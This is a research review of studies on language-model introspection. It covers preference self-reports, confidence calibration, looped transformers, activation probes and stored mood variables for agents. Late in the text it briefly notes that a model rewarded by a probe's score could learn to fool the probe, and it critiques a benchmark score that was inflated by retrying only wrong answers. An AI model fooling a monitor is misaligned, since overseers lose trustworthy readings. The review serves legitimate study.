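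Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for signs of grounding inside the network in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, each with a hidden vector p of five random preference weights. An option's value is the sum of pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ), where xᵢ is an attribute such as price, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range. For a simplified example with two attributes, suppose a character weights price at −100 and capacity at +50. A washing machine at 0.8 of the price range and 0.9 of the capacity range is worth −80 + 45 = −35. Another at 0.3 and 0.2 is worth −30 + 10 = −20, so the model should choose the second.

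The training data contained only choices and never mentioned the weights. Atkinson and colleagues estimated the weights the model used by fitting a logistic regression to its choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute. The correlation between the estimated and stated weights measures how faithful the self-description is.

After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices matched the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its self-descriptions only weakly matched its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to describe its preferences accurately without any training on descriptions. The smaller Qwen models did not learn to do this, and the descriptions given by those with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up tending to contradict their choices.

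Where the preferences are stored probably explains part of the change. Removing the trained weights layer by layer showed that the faithful checkpoint relied on layers five or six places earlier than the unfaithful one did. In a 14-billion-parameter model that otherwise described itself poorly, restricting training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made its self-descriptions much more faithful. Preferences stored early may be available to the later layers that put them into words.

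Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models to see whether they could tell faithful models from unfaithful ones without reading the reports. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data through an adapter, a small set of changes to the existing weights. One adapter was applied to the early checkpoint and the other to the late one.

To compare the two tasks, the researchers gradually turned on each adapter and estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the model's choices. They did the same for the numbers in the self-report, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists of importance scores. A value of 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions for both tasks, and a value near 0 would mean that the tasks relied on unrelated parts.

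The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36), so the groups clearly differ. Atkinson and colleagues give no accuracy rate for classifying single models, because the scores overlap. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, the published averages and spreads imply that a random faithful model would score higher than a random unfaithful one roughly 82% of the time. A low score is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because some faithful models also had low scores.

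Every faithful model was built on the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the early checkpoint, so the measure might partly reflect how long the underlying model had trained. A second test avoids this problem by comparing the 100 characters within the early checkpoint. Similarity was still higher for characters whose preferences the model described more faithfully, but the correlation was only 0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375. The method is promising but can't yet confirm that an individual model's self-report is accurate.

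Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found similar evidence in a more realistic task. They gave Qwen3 8B multiple-choice questions containing a hint and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. The target explanations were based on the model's behaviour before training and were not updated. A penalty kept its behaviour close to the original, but the behaviour still drifted somewhat, so some of the explanations became out of date.

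Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time (82% for judgements of people's conduct and 63% for refusals). If it had only memorised explanations, it should have described its old behaviour. The effect reversed in the model trained without the penalty. Guo and colleagues also copied activations between questions. Changes that shifted the answer usually shifted the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 for the model trained without the penalty.

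A self-report is more trustworthy when it has a shared cause of this kind, but like other self-predictions, it needn't involve a meta-level state. Guo and colleagues state that they make no claim about metacognitive awareness.

### A new skill or access to states in general?

The main worry about training is that it teaches a model to describe the patterns in its training data without improving its other self-reports. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's results partly support this. After training the model on one type of concept vector, they tested it on vectors calculated in other ways. It detected 64% to 96% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the originals (a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more), but at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. The model had learned to recognise a family of directions, and it mostly failed to report other disturbances of the same size.

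Transfer between questions about injections is also limited. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained Llama 1B to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection. Its accuracy, averaged over layers and strengths, rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. They then tested the model on a task it had not practised, identifying which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2% in the best version, which they present as transfer, but guessing would give 50%. At the best combination of layer and strengths, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so the skill carries over in some conditions. Both tasks may also rely on the same cue, since each requires the model to find the most disturbed sentence.

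Confidence is a better test case because it arises without injection. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B answer each training question several times. They measured how often the answers agreed, converted that rate into a realistic probability of being correct, and trained the models to state that probability.

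On school mathematics, the average gap between GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The chance that it stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in an incorrect one rose from 0.53 to 0.76, where guessing would give 0.5. Its answers did not become more accurate overall, so the improvement was in its stated confidence. The models also improved, but by less, on medical and legal questions, which were not part of the training.

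Steyvers and colleagues also asked the models which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on rating single answers did not reliably improve performance on this comparison, or vice versa. Each should have helped the other if training had given the models better access to a general state of uncertainty. Training on both tasks together produced broader gains. This may mean that a model needs training on several kinds of question about a state before it learns to use the state itself, or that the model has learned two skills. Liu and colleagues consider it unsettled whether metacognitive abilities in language models are general or task-specific.

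The best evidence that self-report training transfers comes from reports about behaviour. Guo and colleagues trained a model to explain its answers to ordinary questions while also teaching it fixed answers to nonsense questions, without explanations. The model could then say how its answers to the nonsense questions would change if the hint in the question were removed in 90.5% of cases. A model that had learned only the explanations predicted these changes at chance. The skill therefore extended to behaviour the model had just learned, though the nonsense questions had the same format and kind of hint as the ordinary ones. A LessWrong post on training models to predict and explain their behaviour reports no known example of such training generalising to a genuinely different task.

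### From injected states to natural ones

Much of this research trains models to report lasting tendencies, and these reports may reveal little about the models' current states. A model can correctly report that it tends to flatter users without registering that it is flattering one now. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to describe behaviours they acquired through fine-tuning, distinguishes tendencies from current states but leaves open whether its own method produces introspection in the strict sense.

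There is little evidence that training a model to report injected current states also helps it report natural ones. *Training Introspective Behavior* lists emotionally charged prompts as an untested case. The forum post *Leveraging Introspection for Alignment* notes the same gap for the single trained vector that improved detection in Gemma. In the closest thing to a test, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe isolated features and then gave it whole activations from ordinary text. Its descriptions predicted where those activations would recur with a correlation of about 0.50, compared with 0.39 for copying the description of the most similar training example. Some ability to decode activations therefore carries over, but only for vectors that the researchers selected and gave to the model.

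An assistant trained to detect injected frustration might miss frustration caused by insults if insults move its activations in a different direction from the training vectors. It might also learn to rely on rude words instead of the state itself. Rubin and colleagues describe a study in which Tang and colleagues (2026) found this kind of reliance on correlated signals and reduced it by training on interventions. Developers could apply this by adding the frustration vector in some polite conversations and suppressing the state in some insulting ones, so that the correct rating matches the activations even when the text suggests otherwise. They would then need to test the assistant on conversations without interventions and compare its ratings with a probe's to see whether the ability had transferred.

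## Do loops inside the model give it better access to its own states?

Training changes a model's weights, but for each token the activations still pass through the layers once, from first to last. Some researchers think this one-way flow keeps models from monitoring themselves. They propose feeding a model's states back into its layers without turning them into text first.

### The argument that self-monitoring needs recurrence

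Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a detailed version of this argument. They define introspection as a system's capacity to simulate and evaluate its own operation, and they want it for an ambitious purpose, an AI that keeps improving itself without outside help. Their case against standard transformers has three steps:

1. Introspection requires recursion without a fixed limit, because a system that simulates itself must also simulate its simulator, and so on.
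2. A single pass through a transformer has a fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that such a pass can only solve problems in a class called uniform TC⁰, roughly those that circuits with a fixed number of stages can solve however long the input is.
3. Written reasoning adds recurrence, but only over tokens. The model rereads what it wrote, not the computation behind it.

The first step claims more than their mathematics proves, which is only that some program can simulate itself for a limited number of steps. They rely on Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that for any computable function f that always gives an answer, some program e behaves exactly like the program f(e). They choose an f that turns a program into a simulation of that program for at most T steps, so the theorem gives them a program that simulates itself for up to T steps. They need this limit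 because without it the simulation might never end and the theorem would not apply.

Most monitoring doesn't need simulation. A car's oil-pressure light responds to one quantity and contains no model of the engine. To rate its frustration, an assistant needs only a meta-level state that represents the frustration, and one extra stage of computation might be enough to produce that state. Complete self-simulation may well matter for a system that rewrites itself, which is the case Zhang and colleagues care about.

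Their argument also gives little support to looped models. They object that loops over hidden states still work on activations, whereas introspection in their sense would need a model of what the weights do.

The third step leaves out attention, which also carries forward the computation behind earlier tokens, as it did in the cached-injection experiment. Kulveit's modest interpretation of that result is that an injected representation persists until later processing reads it.

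### Confidence stored without a loop

Models can also carry ordinary confidence forward in the same way. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions along with its own earlier answers and asked how confident it was. The prompt ended with a colon, after which the model had to name a confidence level. At the colon, it could either work out its confidence or retrieve an assessment it had stored earlier.

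To find out, the researchers added vectors for high or low confidence at single positions. At the line break just after the answer, this raised or lowered the model's stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the colon, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering the token right after the line break had no effect. They also copied the line break's activations from one question to another. When the model had been sure of an answer, activations from a low-confidence question lowered its confidence more than activations from another high-confidence question did.

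The stored state explained a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's tokens did not, so it was more than a record of those probabilities. A standard transformer can therefore assess its answer, store the assessment and use it in a later report without a loop or written reasoning in between.

Restoring the line break's activations after corrupting the answer brought back only part of the lost confidence, so other routes probably contribute. The model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well (AUROC 0.71). Because the answer reached the model as text, the same mechanism might rate another model's answer just as well.

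### Two ways to build a loop

Loops aren't necessary for self-monitoring, then, but they could still improve it. A looped transformer treats a block of layers as one function f and applies it repeatedly to its own output:

h₁ = f(h₀), h₂ = f(h₁), h₃ = f(h₂), …

Ouro, the looped model that researchers have studied most on this question, runs its layers four times per token and predicts the next token only after the last loop. The larger version has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers.

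*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs. In a carry loop, such as Ouro's, the model receives the prompt once, and afterwards the prompt exists only in the looped state. In a re-read loop, the model receives the prompt again on every pass. A simple example of a re-read loop is h ← 0.5h + e, where h is the looped state and e stands for the prompt. If e is 1, starting at h = 0 gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and starting at h = 10 gives 6, 4 and 3. Both sequences approach 2, so the effect of the starting point fades.

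Real models behave similarly. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise to the starting state, re-read models were largely unaffected even by noise fifty times as large as the state. Carry models produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large. Re-read loops are more robust, but they may also erase a disturbance before the model can report it.

A loop that always runs four times has a fixed depth. Ouro's four passes through 48 layers amount to one pass through 192 layers with repeated weights. Looping gives the model more computation per token but no new kind of access to its states, because later layers in any transformer already process what earlier layers computed.

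To control when it stops looping, a model would need some assessment of its own progress. Ouro has an exit gate, a small trained component that reads the state after each loop and predicts whether to stop. In Olszowiec and colleagues' tests, 76% to 89% of answer tokens in the Ouro models and two others had settled by the first loop, meaning that the top-scoring token no longer changed. Ouro's gate signalled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 loops after that point. The later loops are still useful because they refine the scores, but the gate is a poor monitor of whether the top-scoring token has settled.

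The other kind of loop runs from one token to the next. Aviss (2025), in *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, added a cache to every layer of Llama 3.1 8B without changing the weights. At each token, the layer mixes its current vector h with its own output c from the previous token:

h_mixed = (1 − α)h + α · norm(c)

Here norm rescales the old output to a standard size, and α was typically 0.027. The feed-forward network processes the mixture, and its output becomes the new c. The model can also run several extra passes before it produces a token. This channel can carry much more information than generated text.

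However, the channel retains information only briefly. If the layers passed the state on unchanged, the direct share from two tokens back would be 0.027², or about 0.07%. The feed-forward networks can amplify what they receive, so some effects may last longer, but nothing in the design holds a value until a relevant event changes it. The software also clears the cache between requests, so an assistant built this way could not use the cache to remember its frustration from the previous turn.

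### Claims of metacognition

Aviss reports that the modified model showed metacognitive behaviour. The main evidence is its response to a prompt that said its training patterns "tell lies" and asked how it feels to think. With α at 0.013, the model repeated words ("a... a... a..."), corrected its descriptions of its feelings, and finally wrote that it was getting confused. The unmodified model wrote a fluent essay about being lost in a sea of uncertainty. With α at 0.027 and no extra passes, the modified model repeatedly wrote "wait" and then "pause", which Aviss suggests may have been a request for more processing time.

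Both versions used the same weights, and Aviss removed randomness by always picking the top-scoring token, so the cache caused the difference in output. The difference shows little about self-awareness, because almost any change to the activations would alter the text.

A second control is more relevant. Because the repeated words become part of the input, the model could have noticed its stutter by reading it. Aviss therefore forced similar repetitions on the unmodified model, which did not comment on them. This counts against the idea that repetition alone produces the comments. However, the evidence consists of individual transcripts, and Aviss concedes that some other pattern of repetition might have produced such comments.

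The study lacks a control for the content of the carried state. Researchers could replace the state with noise of the same size, or with the state from an unrelated conversation. If the model still wrote that it was confused, the comments would not depend on what the state contained. Researchers could also delete the duplicate words from the visible text while leaving the cache alone. If the comments continued after that deletion, they would be much better evidence of an internal route.

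The paper reports 89.01% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with a published 84.50% for the original model. But Aviss first ran every problem with two passes per token and then retried only the wrong answers with four, which requires knowing which answers are wrong. Before the retries, the cache had not improved the score on GSM8K or on the ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. The model had missed 224 of 1,319 GSM8K problems, for a score of 83.0%. Its first-round ARC score was 86.3%, compared with 86.86% for the original model with the same prompt.

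Later work also suggests a simpler explanation, that the first model probably stuttered because its frozen weights had never learned to handle the carried state. In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, Aviss (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to use a carried state and compared it with the same model trained on the same data without one. On difficult science questions, both models repeated about 11% of their sentences when they ran one pass per token.

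The second version provides some evidence that a carried state helps with reasoning. On the 198 science questions, it scored 51.0% in one single-pass run and 55.1% in another with different batch settings, while the comparison model scored 46.0%. Its headline score of 61.1% again depends on knowing the correct answers, because it counts a question as solved if any of up to four depths solves it. Giving every question four passes, and so more chances to use the model's own states, lowered the score to 42.9%. Of the 109 questions that the model had answered correctly with one pass, it got 36 wrong with four.

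### Ouro with one to eight loops

Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, tested more directly whether looping brings a model's reports closer to its internal states. They start from an ordering of three accuracies:

task performance ≤ self-verification ≤ probe accuracy

Self-verification means judging whether an answer is correct. A model can always do this by solving the problem again and comparing the results, so its best verification accuracy should be at least as high as its best task accuracy. The model computes its verdict from its final activations, and a probe could copy that computation, so the best possible probe should be at least as accurate as the verdict. If a probe is more accurate, the model's activations contain information about correctness that its verdict doesn't reflect.

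The ordering holds only for the best possible strategies and probes. A particular linear probe at one layer can do worse than the model's own verdict.

Chen and colleagues ran four Ouro models with one to eight loops. The models judged whether answers to user questions were safe and whether solutions to mathematical problems were correct. Linear probes, trained on 16,000 examples per task, made the same judgements from activations four fifths of the way through the layers. With more loops, the models' judgements generally became more accurate, and the gap between their accuracy and that of the probes narrowed. But the gap narrowed partly because the probes slowly became less accurate, and a model gains little if its judgements match its states because the states have become less informative.

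Two features of the design limit what these results can show about self-monitoring. The Ouro models judged answers they had not written, since the mathematical solutions came from a much larger Qwen model and the safety examples from an existing dataset. The models were also trained with four loops, so the runs with five to eight used more loops than they had trained with. Olszowiec and colleagues found that the base versions of Ouro became worse at predicting the next word of a prompt after the fourth loop.

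In the reasoning-tuned versions, calibration worsened even earlier. The average gap between the models' confidence in the next word and their accuracy rose from 0.13–0.14 at the first loop to 0.18–0.21 at the last. If looping helped these models track their own uncertainty, the gap should have shrunk.

Chen and colleagues also injected 50 concepts at different loops and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. Detection, corrected for false alarms, rose with the total number of loops. The models also detected injections more often when they were made close to the final loop, although the researchers had expected early injections to be easier to report because the model would have more passes left in which to detect them. The models became better at naming the concept only when it was injected in the final loop.

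This pattern resembles direct steering more than continuous monitoring. If the vectors were injected at the layer they came from, an injection in the last of four loops would occur 95% of the way to the output. That would leave little computation for noticing the injection, but an injection there could still readily make a particular word more likely. In Lindsey's study, late injections likewise made Claude mention a concept without recognising the injection. Chen and colleagues stress that they studied one kind of looped model and that better training might change the result.

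### Predicting a wrong answer from 48 tokens

A looped model may carry useful information about its own progress without reporting it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) looked for such information in a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro. The current version of the paper, from November 2026, corrects errors in earlier ones. The earlier versions tested a probe on text up to the final answer line, but the model had often stated its conclusion before that line.

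In the new test, the model solves logic puzzles, deciding whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. The probe reads the activations over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excludes cases where the model has already stated an answer by then. On the first set of questions, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be correct. Token confidence, meaning the probabilities of the tokens the model had picked, gave an AUROC of 0.515, close to chance.

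To test whether the probe had only recognised hard questions, Kirin generated 1,164 new puzzles and gave the comparison predictor six facts about each one, including the length of the proof and the correct option.

| Comparison | Without activations | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|
| First set, token confidence only | 0.515 | 0.758 |
| Second set, token confidence only | 0.530 | 0.683 |
| Second set, with facts about the question | 0.681 | 0.683 |
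| Second set, two answers to the same question | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The probe's advantage disappears in the third row. Combining both sources gave 0.734, but the improvement of 0.053 had a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true improvement could be zero.

The last row holds difficulty constant by comparing one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so something in the first 48 tokens distinguishes correct attempts from incorrect ones. It seems to be partly haste, because the probe scored the correct answer higher in 76% of pairs where the incorrect attempt reached an answer first, but in only 52% of the others.

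The text also contains this information, though. DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin trained to read the same text, scored 0.72 on the same pairs, and even a simple classifier based on word counts reached 75%. An outside reader of the transcript would therefore do about as well as the probe. The within-question result is also unconfirmed elsewhere. The probe was right in 53% of pairs on school mathematics and 57% on another version of Ouro, and both intervals include chance.

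Kirin also examined how readable the states are at each loop, using a probe that picks the best of several finished answers. At layer 8, the probe was right 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, where chance was 28%. Chen and colleagues found that probes got worse with more loops, but they read a later layer, used different tasks and ran up to eight loops. A probe of the same type also worked on MiniCPM, a standard transformer, where it was right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for Ouro on the same questions. The models differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to looping. The loops do clearly give researchers a series of snapshots in which to watch the information develop.

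### A readable state is not a state the model reads

Kirin calls the signal "proto-introspection" because the study doesn't show that the model itself has access to it. A probe can detect a pattern that no later layer uses, just as a cuff can measure a patient's blood pressure when the patient feels nothing.

The signal was useful to people outside the model. When Kirin let a probe reject the least promising 30% of finished answers, accuracy on the rest was 92.6%, compared with 88.4% when simple features such as length and token confidence made the choice. But every attempt to make the model generate better answers failed:

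- Kirin steered the model along directions chosen in seven different ways, and none consistently raised its success rate.
- Copying the computation partway through and disturbing the copies found a correct answer in 61% of cases, while ordinary repeated sampling found one in 75%.
- Giving extra loops to the questions that a probe marked as hard worked no better than giving them out at random. Ouro's own exit gate did no better in any robust way.
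- Training a small adapter to link a direction to correct answers changed accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

Most of these tests were small, and the steering directions came from older probes, not from the one that reads the first 48 tokens. The signal may therefore still be useful to the model. But the tests do show that researchers who can read a state can't necessarily use it to control behaviour.

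The second State Stream Transformer also has information in its state that a probe can read but the model can't use. Aviss trained a probe to predict, from the state at the first generated token, whether another pass per token would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. On questions left out of its training, the probe caught 29 of 48 such cases, or 60%. Flagging the same share of questions at random would have caught about 37%. The model has no mechanism for stopping in time, so it spoils correct answers even though the probe can partly predict when this will happen.

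Kumaran and colleagues showed that a standard transformer reads its stored confidence when reporting how confident it is, since changing the stored state changed the report. The closest equivalent for Ouro is the injection test, in which the models mostly failed to name concepts injected before the last loop.

Kirin's best guess is that nothing in training connects the readable signal to the model's outcomes, and that developers would have to train the connection in. They could, for example, reward the model according to the probe's score, but the model could then learn to fool the probe instead of reasoning better.

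## Does an external state that is fed back make an agent more consistent?

The loops described above lose their contents when a request ends. Developers can also store a variable outside the model, such as a frustration score that the software updates and writes into each prompt. They can keep it for as long as they like, even if the conversation is no longer in the prompt, and they don't need to retrain the model.

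### The case for storing a state outside the model

In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, Subaharan (2026) argues that agents change tone abruptly, even with a full record of the conversation, because nothing limits how fast they can change. Human moods shift gradually, and an external state that moves only part of the way toward a new value at each turn could make an agent change gradually too.

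In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues against introspection in language models on the grounds that introspection takes time, so the subject who has a state must still exist when the judgement about that state is complete. In a chat model, only the text of the conversation connects one turn to the next. Zakharova follows the philosopher Jonathan Birch in holding that this is not enough for a subject to persist. Even Derek Parfit's undemanding account of personal identity over time requires memories, beliefs and desires that cause later ones in the right way. On this view, an assistant that reports frustration is like a character in a novel who keeps a diary, because however detailed and consistent the diary is, no real subject is introspecting.

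Zakharova accepts that models have memory, but objects that this memory is an outside record they read at each step. A stored variable, such as a valence score in the prompt, is another such record, and a much shorter one, so it doesn't answer the objection.

Zakharova's other two arguments count more directly against such a module. People who feel hungry can't wonder whether the hungry person is someone else, whereas a line reading "valence −0.4" could describe anyone. A system that measures, regulates and reports a quantity does no more than a network of smart thermostats, which nobody credits with introspection. Zakharova also acknowledges that some readers will think a subject could exist for a single pass through the layers and introspect during it. If they are right, introspection doesn't need a lasting state.

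Zakharova allows that a model could monitor itself functionally without being a subject. Functional self-monitoring only requires the module to keep a state stable and make the agent act on it.

### A transcript carries state too

In some tasks, agents have too much inertia, whereas the argument from inertia assumes that an agent with only a transcript has too little. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents in eight environments, including a maze and an online shop, and found that the agents imitated their own earlier replies. For example, when an agent wrote the tenth token of a reply, it attended unusually strongly to tokens near the tenth position in previous replies.

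Wan and colleagues found that deleting most of the history helped. They let the transcript grow to 12 rounds and then cut it back to the latest one. Qwen3 8B averaged 68.9 points with this method, compared with 54.4 with its full history, and GPT-4o-mini averaged 71.1, compared with 64.6. Adding a written summary of the deleted rounds gave Qwen almost the same score (68.8), so most of the benefit seems to come from deleting the history.

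*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations. A model's final answer usually stayed close in meaning to the reply before it, whether the earlier conversation was sound or misleading.

A transcript can influence an agent's behavior more than its persona prompt does. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which researchers gave an authoritarian agent the memory store and conversation history of a reference agent, and vice versa, but left each agent's persona prompt in place. Each then behaved like the agent whose history it had received. All 88 of the passages they wrote before acting were closer in vocabulary to that agent's writing than to their own. A mood can also persist inside the model after the words that prompted it. Probes in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025)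 could track the user's emotion through the replies of two small models, where anger and fear faded more slowly than joy.

These experiments show that a fair test must compare a stored variable with an ordinary transcript, because the transcript already produces a good deal of persistence. None of them shows that an agent's emotional tone changes smoothly, which is Subaharan's goal.

### Twenty-five turns with a stored mood

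Subaharan's agent ran on a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B. Its mood was made up of three numbers that all started at zero: valence (how pleasant the mood is), arousal (how energised) and dominance (how much in control).

After each turn, a program called VADER scored the text by looking up its words in a list of positive and negative terms. Subaharan used the overall score as valence, its absolute value as arousal, and the difference between its positive and negative parts as dominance. Arousal therefore adds no information beyond valence. A score of −0.6 always gives an arousal of 0.6, so a furious message and a mournful one can get identical scores. The program also scores the user's words with the model's, without distinguishing whose mood they express.

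Let aₜ be the stored state at turn t and âₜ the new score. The first-order rule moves the state a fraction α of the way towards the score:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + α(âₜ − aₜ)

The second-order rule adds a velocity u, which carries over from turn to turn in proportion to a momentum μ:

uₜ₊₁ = μuₜ + (1 − μ)(âₜ − aₜ)

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + uₜ₊₁

At each turn, the software described the current state in the prompt. Every run used the same scripted 25-turn philosophical conversation, in which the user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan compared four conditions, with five runs each, and analysed only valence.

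A run counted as recovered if valence rose above zero after its lowest point. Hysteresis is the area between valence's path down and its path back up, so a larger value means the state depends more on its history.

| Condition | Runs that recovered | Recovery turn | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no stored state | 0 of 5 | none | 0 |
| First-order | 5 of 5 | 14 | 4.36 |
| Second-order, momentum 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 14 | 6.85 |
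| Second-order, momentum 0.95 | 0 of 5 | none | 21.19 |

Subaharan concludes that a stored state makes the agent's mood coherent and lets it recover, and that too much momentum leaves it stuck.

### The same inertia without a language model

Simple arithmetic reproduces most of this pattern. Suppose the momentum is 0.8, the state and velocity start at zero, and the score is −0.5 for five turns and +0.5 afterwards. On the first turn, the velocity is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−0.5 − 0) = −0.10, so the state moves to −0.10. On the second, the velocity is 0.8 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × (−0.5 + 0.10) = −0.16, so the state moves to −0.26.

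| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| State | −0.10 | −0.26 | −0.44 | −0.59 | −0.69 | −0.54 | −0.21 | +0.20 |

The state falls with a delay, sinks below any score it has received, and takes three friendly turns to become positive. If the friendly turns continue, it overshoots to about 1.05 at turn 12, which is more than twice the score that drives it and above VADER's maximum of 1. Subaharan reports the same delayed fall, deeper low and overshoot as effects on the agent, but they follow from the update rule and would appear even without a language model.

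The rule may also explain why the runs with the highest momentum never recovered. Under a constant score, the state oscillates with a period of 2π / arccos(√μ) turns. That is about 14 turns for a momentum of 0.8 and 28 for 0.95, so the conversation may have ended before the state could swing back.

### A copy of the score, one turn late

The first-order condition matters most for the claim that storage itself helps, because it has storage without momentum. Subaharan set α to 1, so the rule becomes aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + (âₜ − aₜ) = âₜ. The old state cancels out, and nothing accumulates or smooths out over time. If the scores are 0.2, −0.5 and −0.4, the states are the same numbers, each one turn later.

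In the control, the state is the current score, aₜ = âₜ, so the recorded curves for the two conditions should be the same but shifted by one turn, unless something else differs. But the control never recovered and had a hysteresis of exactly zero, while the first-order runs all recovered and had a hysteresis of 4.36. The difference must come from the delay, from feeding the state back into the prompt, or from how Subaharan measured the outcomes.

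The delay is a poor explanation because shifting a curve by one turn mid-conversation doesn't remove its recovery. Feedback could matter, since the state in the prompt may have changed the model's replies and therefore their scores. But Subaharan left out error bars on hysteresis because it varied little or not at all between runs, even though each run sampled different replies. This suggests that the scripted user messages largely determined the scores. If so, the control's valence should have dipped when the user became hostile, but it stayed near zero throughout.

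Subaharan describes the control's zero hysteresis as true "by construction", but the formula doesn't guarantee it. A score that drops quickly and climbs back slowly encloses an area, which the formula counts as hysteresis, even without any memory of earlier states. If the software held the control variable at zero, that would produce both of the control's results, no recovery and no hysteresis. The comparison would then be uninformative, but this is only a guess, because the published method doesn't describe the control that way.

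The recovery turns are puzzling too. Under the printed rule, the first-order state at turn 14 is the score from turn 13, when the user was still hostile. The state with momentum 0.8 should take longer to recover, as it does in the worked example, but both states recovered at the same turn. Perhaps VADER scored some of the hostile philosophy as positive, or the software logged the state at a different point from the one in the equations.

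The larger problem, which even a perfect control wouldn't solve, is that Subaharan measured recovery and hysteresis in the stored variable and didn't separately measure whether the replies were more consistent. The only check on the text was a calibration in which the model answered one fixed prompt under different settings of the state, and its tone visibly changed. This supports the modest claim that the model responds to the description in its prompt. Raters who don't know the condition could score the transcripts, which Subaharan logged in full, to find out whether the agent became more consistent.

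### Judging what the agents write

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sentipolis*, did have the conversations rated. They simulated a small town with 25 characters for twelve hours, in 36 steps of 20 minutes. Each character had a stored mood with the same kind of three dimensions, which events changed and which faded towards neutral:

s(t + Δt) = s(t) · 2^(−Δt/T)

The half-life T was set at 120 minutes, so a mood lost half its strength in six steps. The software also attached moods to memories, so that remembering an old quarrel could bring back the feelings that went with it. It looked up which emotion words people had used for similar mood values, had a model write a vivid paragraph about the character's mood, and put this paragraph in the prompt instead of the numbers.

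Three judge models from different companies rated the conversations. The table shows their scores out of 10 for emotional continuity, meaning whether a character's emotional stance stays coherent within and between meetings. The percentages compare each score with the same model's score in an older simulation without moods.

| Model playing the characters | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judge: GPT-5.1 | Judge: DeepSeek-V3.2 |
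|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9 (+68%) | 5.4 (+97%) | 5.4 (+189%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.7 (+222%) | 6.7 (+110%) | 6.5 (+316%) |
| Grok 4 | 5.7 (+30%) | 5.6 (−6%) | 6.5 (+10%) |

The gains for GPT-5.2 are large in absolute terms, and even larger in relative terms because it started at only 1.6 to 3.2 points. Linguists who rated a subset of the conversations agreed closely about continuity (0.871 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The ratings are much better evidence than a smooth curve of the stored variable, because the judges saw only what the characters wrote.

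The module had drawbacks. GPT-4o-mini became 7% to 26% less believable, perhaps because it treated the mood description as an instruction to exaggerate. Grok showed slightly less empathy, which Fu and colleagues attribute to its focusing too much on its own mood. Some characters also broke social norms a little more often. Fu and colleagues welcome this as realistic, but the developers of a spreadsheet assistant would not want it to be consistently rude.

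It is less clear that the stored numbers caused the improvement. Fu and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time, using the model Kimi K2 and a single judge. Continuity fell by 1.72 points when the mood no longer reached the character's memories and replies, and by 1.94 when the character received the raw numbers without the paragraph. (The published table labels the subtraction in the opposite order, so this reading relies on the accompanying discussion.) Numbers alone did no better than no mood at all, so the benefit depended on the paragraph. Removing the gradual fading barely affected continuity, though it made the characters less believable.

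The missing comparison is with characters that receive an equally vivid paragraph the model itself carried over from the last meeting, with no numbers or decay behind it. If these characters scored as well, that would suggest a written note is enough.

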